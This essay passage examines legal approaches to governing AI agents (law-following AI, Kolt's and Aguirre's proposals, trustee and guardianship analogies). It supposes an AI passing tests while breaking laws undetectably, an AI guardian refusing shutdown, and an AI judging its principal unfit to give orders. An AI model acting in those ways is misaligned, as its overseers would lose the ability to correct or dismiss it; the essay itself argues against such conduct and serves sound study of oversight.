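In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents, particularly in high-stakes settings such as government, should refuse to break important laws even when their principals order them to. An official then couldn't use a million agents to commit crimes that human staff would refuse to. The proposal mostly extends agency law, since section 8.09 requires obedience only to lawful instructions.

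Because punishment may not deter an AI, Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, turns to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who described people who treat the law as a standard for their own conduct rather than merely predicting when they will be punished. An agent like this might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. Simply telling current agents to obey the law sometimes improves their compliance. But nobody knows how to make a superhuman agent see itself as bound by the law, and such an agent might behave well in tests and break the law in ways people could not detect.

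The law may also be too weak. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's financial information and laws and telling it to seek "maximum profit legally". Schneier expects it to find new loopholes, including some that humans could not understand. Billions of quick decisions could also be destructive together, even if each is harmless.

The wholesaler's owner would gain little from a law-following agent, because businesses routinely pledge stock lawfully and her linked contracts might be lawful too. Such an agent mainly protects other people from its principal. It also takes some control away from her, since it decides whether her orders are lawful and may refuse a lawful one by mistake.

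### Courts that rely on AI

The protections in trusts and guardianship assume that a court is separate from the person it supervises. Kolt expects this assumption to become less true. Brazilian city officials used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some US federal judges have used it for research and drafting. If an AI guardian and a judge's AI assistant run on the same model, they may share blind spots, much as AI models used as judges often make the same mistakes.

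AI systems could also help write the rules that bind them. Several Claude models contributed to Anthropic's constitution for Claude and in many cases wrote first drafts. Kolt worries about laws that change faster than people can learn them, or that rest on reasoning people cannot follow. Under such laws, a ward could have a right to go to court even though no one could say what the law required of the guardian.

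Kolt points out that the law has long governed, with mixed results, corporations and governments whose abilities exceed any human's. This suggests that control does not require one person to understand everything, since no individual understands all that a large bank does. But a bank consists of people, whom an investigator can question one at a time and who sometimes report their employer. A superhuman AI agent may have no part that thinks at human speed or has a reason to disclose what the agent does.

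Some scholars want to make AI agents full participants in the legal system, with rights of their own, partly so that the agents can make mutually beneficial deals with people. Kolt thinks this could backfire, because companies have used their legal status to shape the law in their favour and AI agents might do the same.

### Not building the agent

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre argues that developers should not build the agents that cause this problem, at least for now. He would block systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, partly by limiting the computing power that developers may use. Developers could still build powerful tools that lack one of these features. He would accept an AI that is superhuman only at designing proteins, but not one that could run a company like his slow executive's.

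His proposal, that a principal who cannot follow an agent should not have one, resembles the old rule on incapacity, applied in advance. Like that rule, it would deprive people of help that might be extremely valuable. The owner could probably afford to lose the 14 per cent saving from linked contracts, but a patient might lose a cure. The ban would also have to bind every developer able to build such systems, in every country, or the most careful developers would merely fall behind. But it is the only one of these proposals that does not require someone to verify the inner loyalty of an agent more capable than they are.

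### Whose judgement?

Trustees and guardians act on their own judgement of someone else's good, which a corrigible AI is meant not to do. A good guardian will stop a confused man from emptying his bank account, and will not resign because he asks. An AI that saw itself as a guardian might likewise refuse an order to shut down. Like the robot in the off-switch game, it would have least reason to defer when it was far more capable than its principal. If its idea of the principal's good was slightly wrong, nobody could correct it.

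Rost describes a related objection by the political scientist Robert Dahl, who argued that rule by wise guardians demands more knowledge and virtue than anyone has shown. A superhuman AI might have the knowledge, but that would not show that it had the virtue. Rost adds that under fiduciary theories of government, people need not have chosen their fiduciary, but the arrangement must remain revocable.

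This is a strong objection to making AI agents guardians, but it does not show that an agent can avoid judging what is good for its principal. Whenever the owner's instructions don't cover a situation, the agent must either do nothing, which can also hurt her, or rely on some view of what she would want or what would benefit her. Even an agent whose only goal is corrigibility has to judge which of 3,000 contracts she needs to hear about.

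Some mixture is therefore unavoidable, and the rules for durable powers of attorney contain a reasonable one. The agent follows the principal's known expectations first, uses its judgement of her interest only where those expectations don't cover the case, and stays within the authority she granted. While she has capacity, she can also revoke that authority for any reason. An AI could interpret her instructions as loyally as a trustee would, without a guardian's power to refuse dismissal. Its opinion of what was good for her would then affect how it did the work, but it would still stop when she told it to.

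This arrangement would fail if the agent could decide that the principal was no longer fit to give orders. Some people sign a power of attorney that takes effect only when they lose capacity, and NCCUSL lets them name the agent to certify that they have. If they name nobody, a doctor or psychologist generally decides. It may be sensible for a mother to give this power to a daughter she has trusted for forty years, but giving it to an AI would be reckless, because the AI would then decide when its own principal's objections stopped counting.

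If the owner actually had a stroke, a court could appoint a human conservator to instruct the purchasing agent in her place, and the agent would again have a principal who could dismiss it. But the conservator probably wouldn't read contracts any faster than she did.
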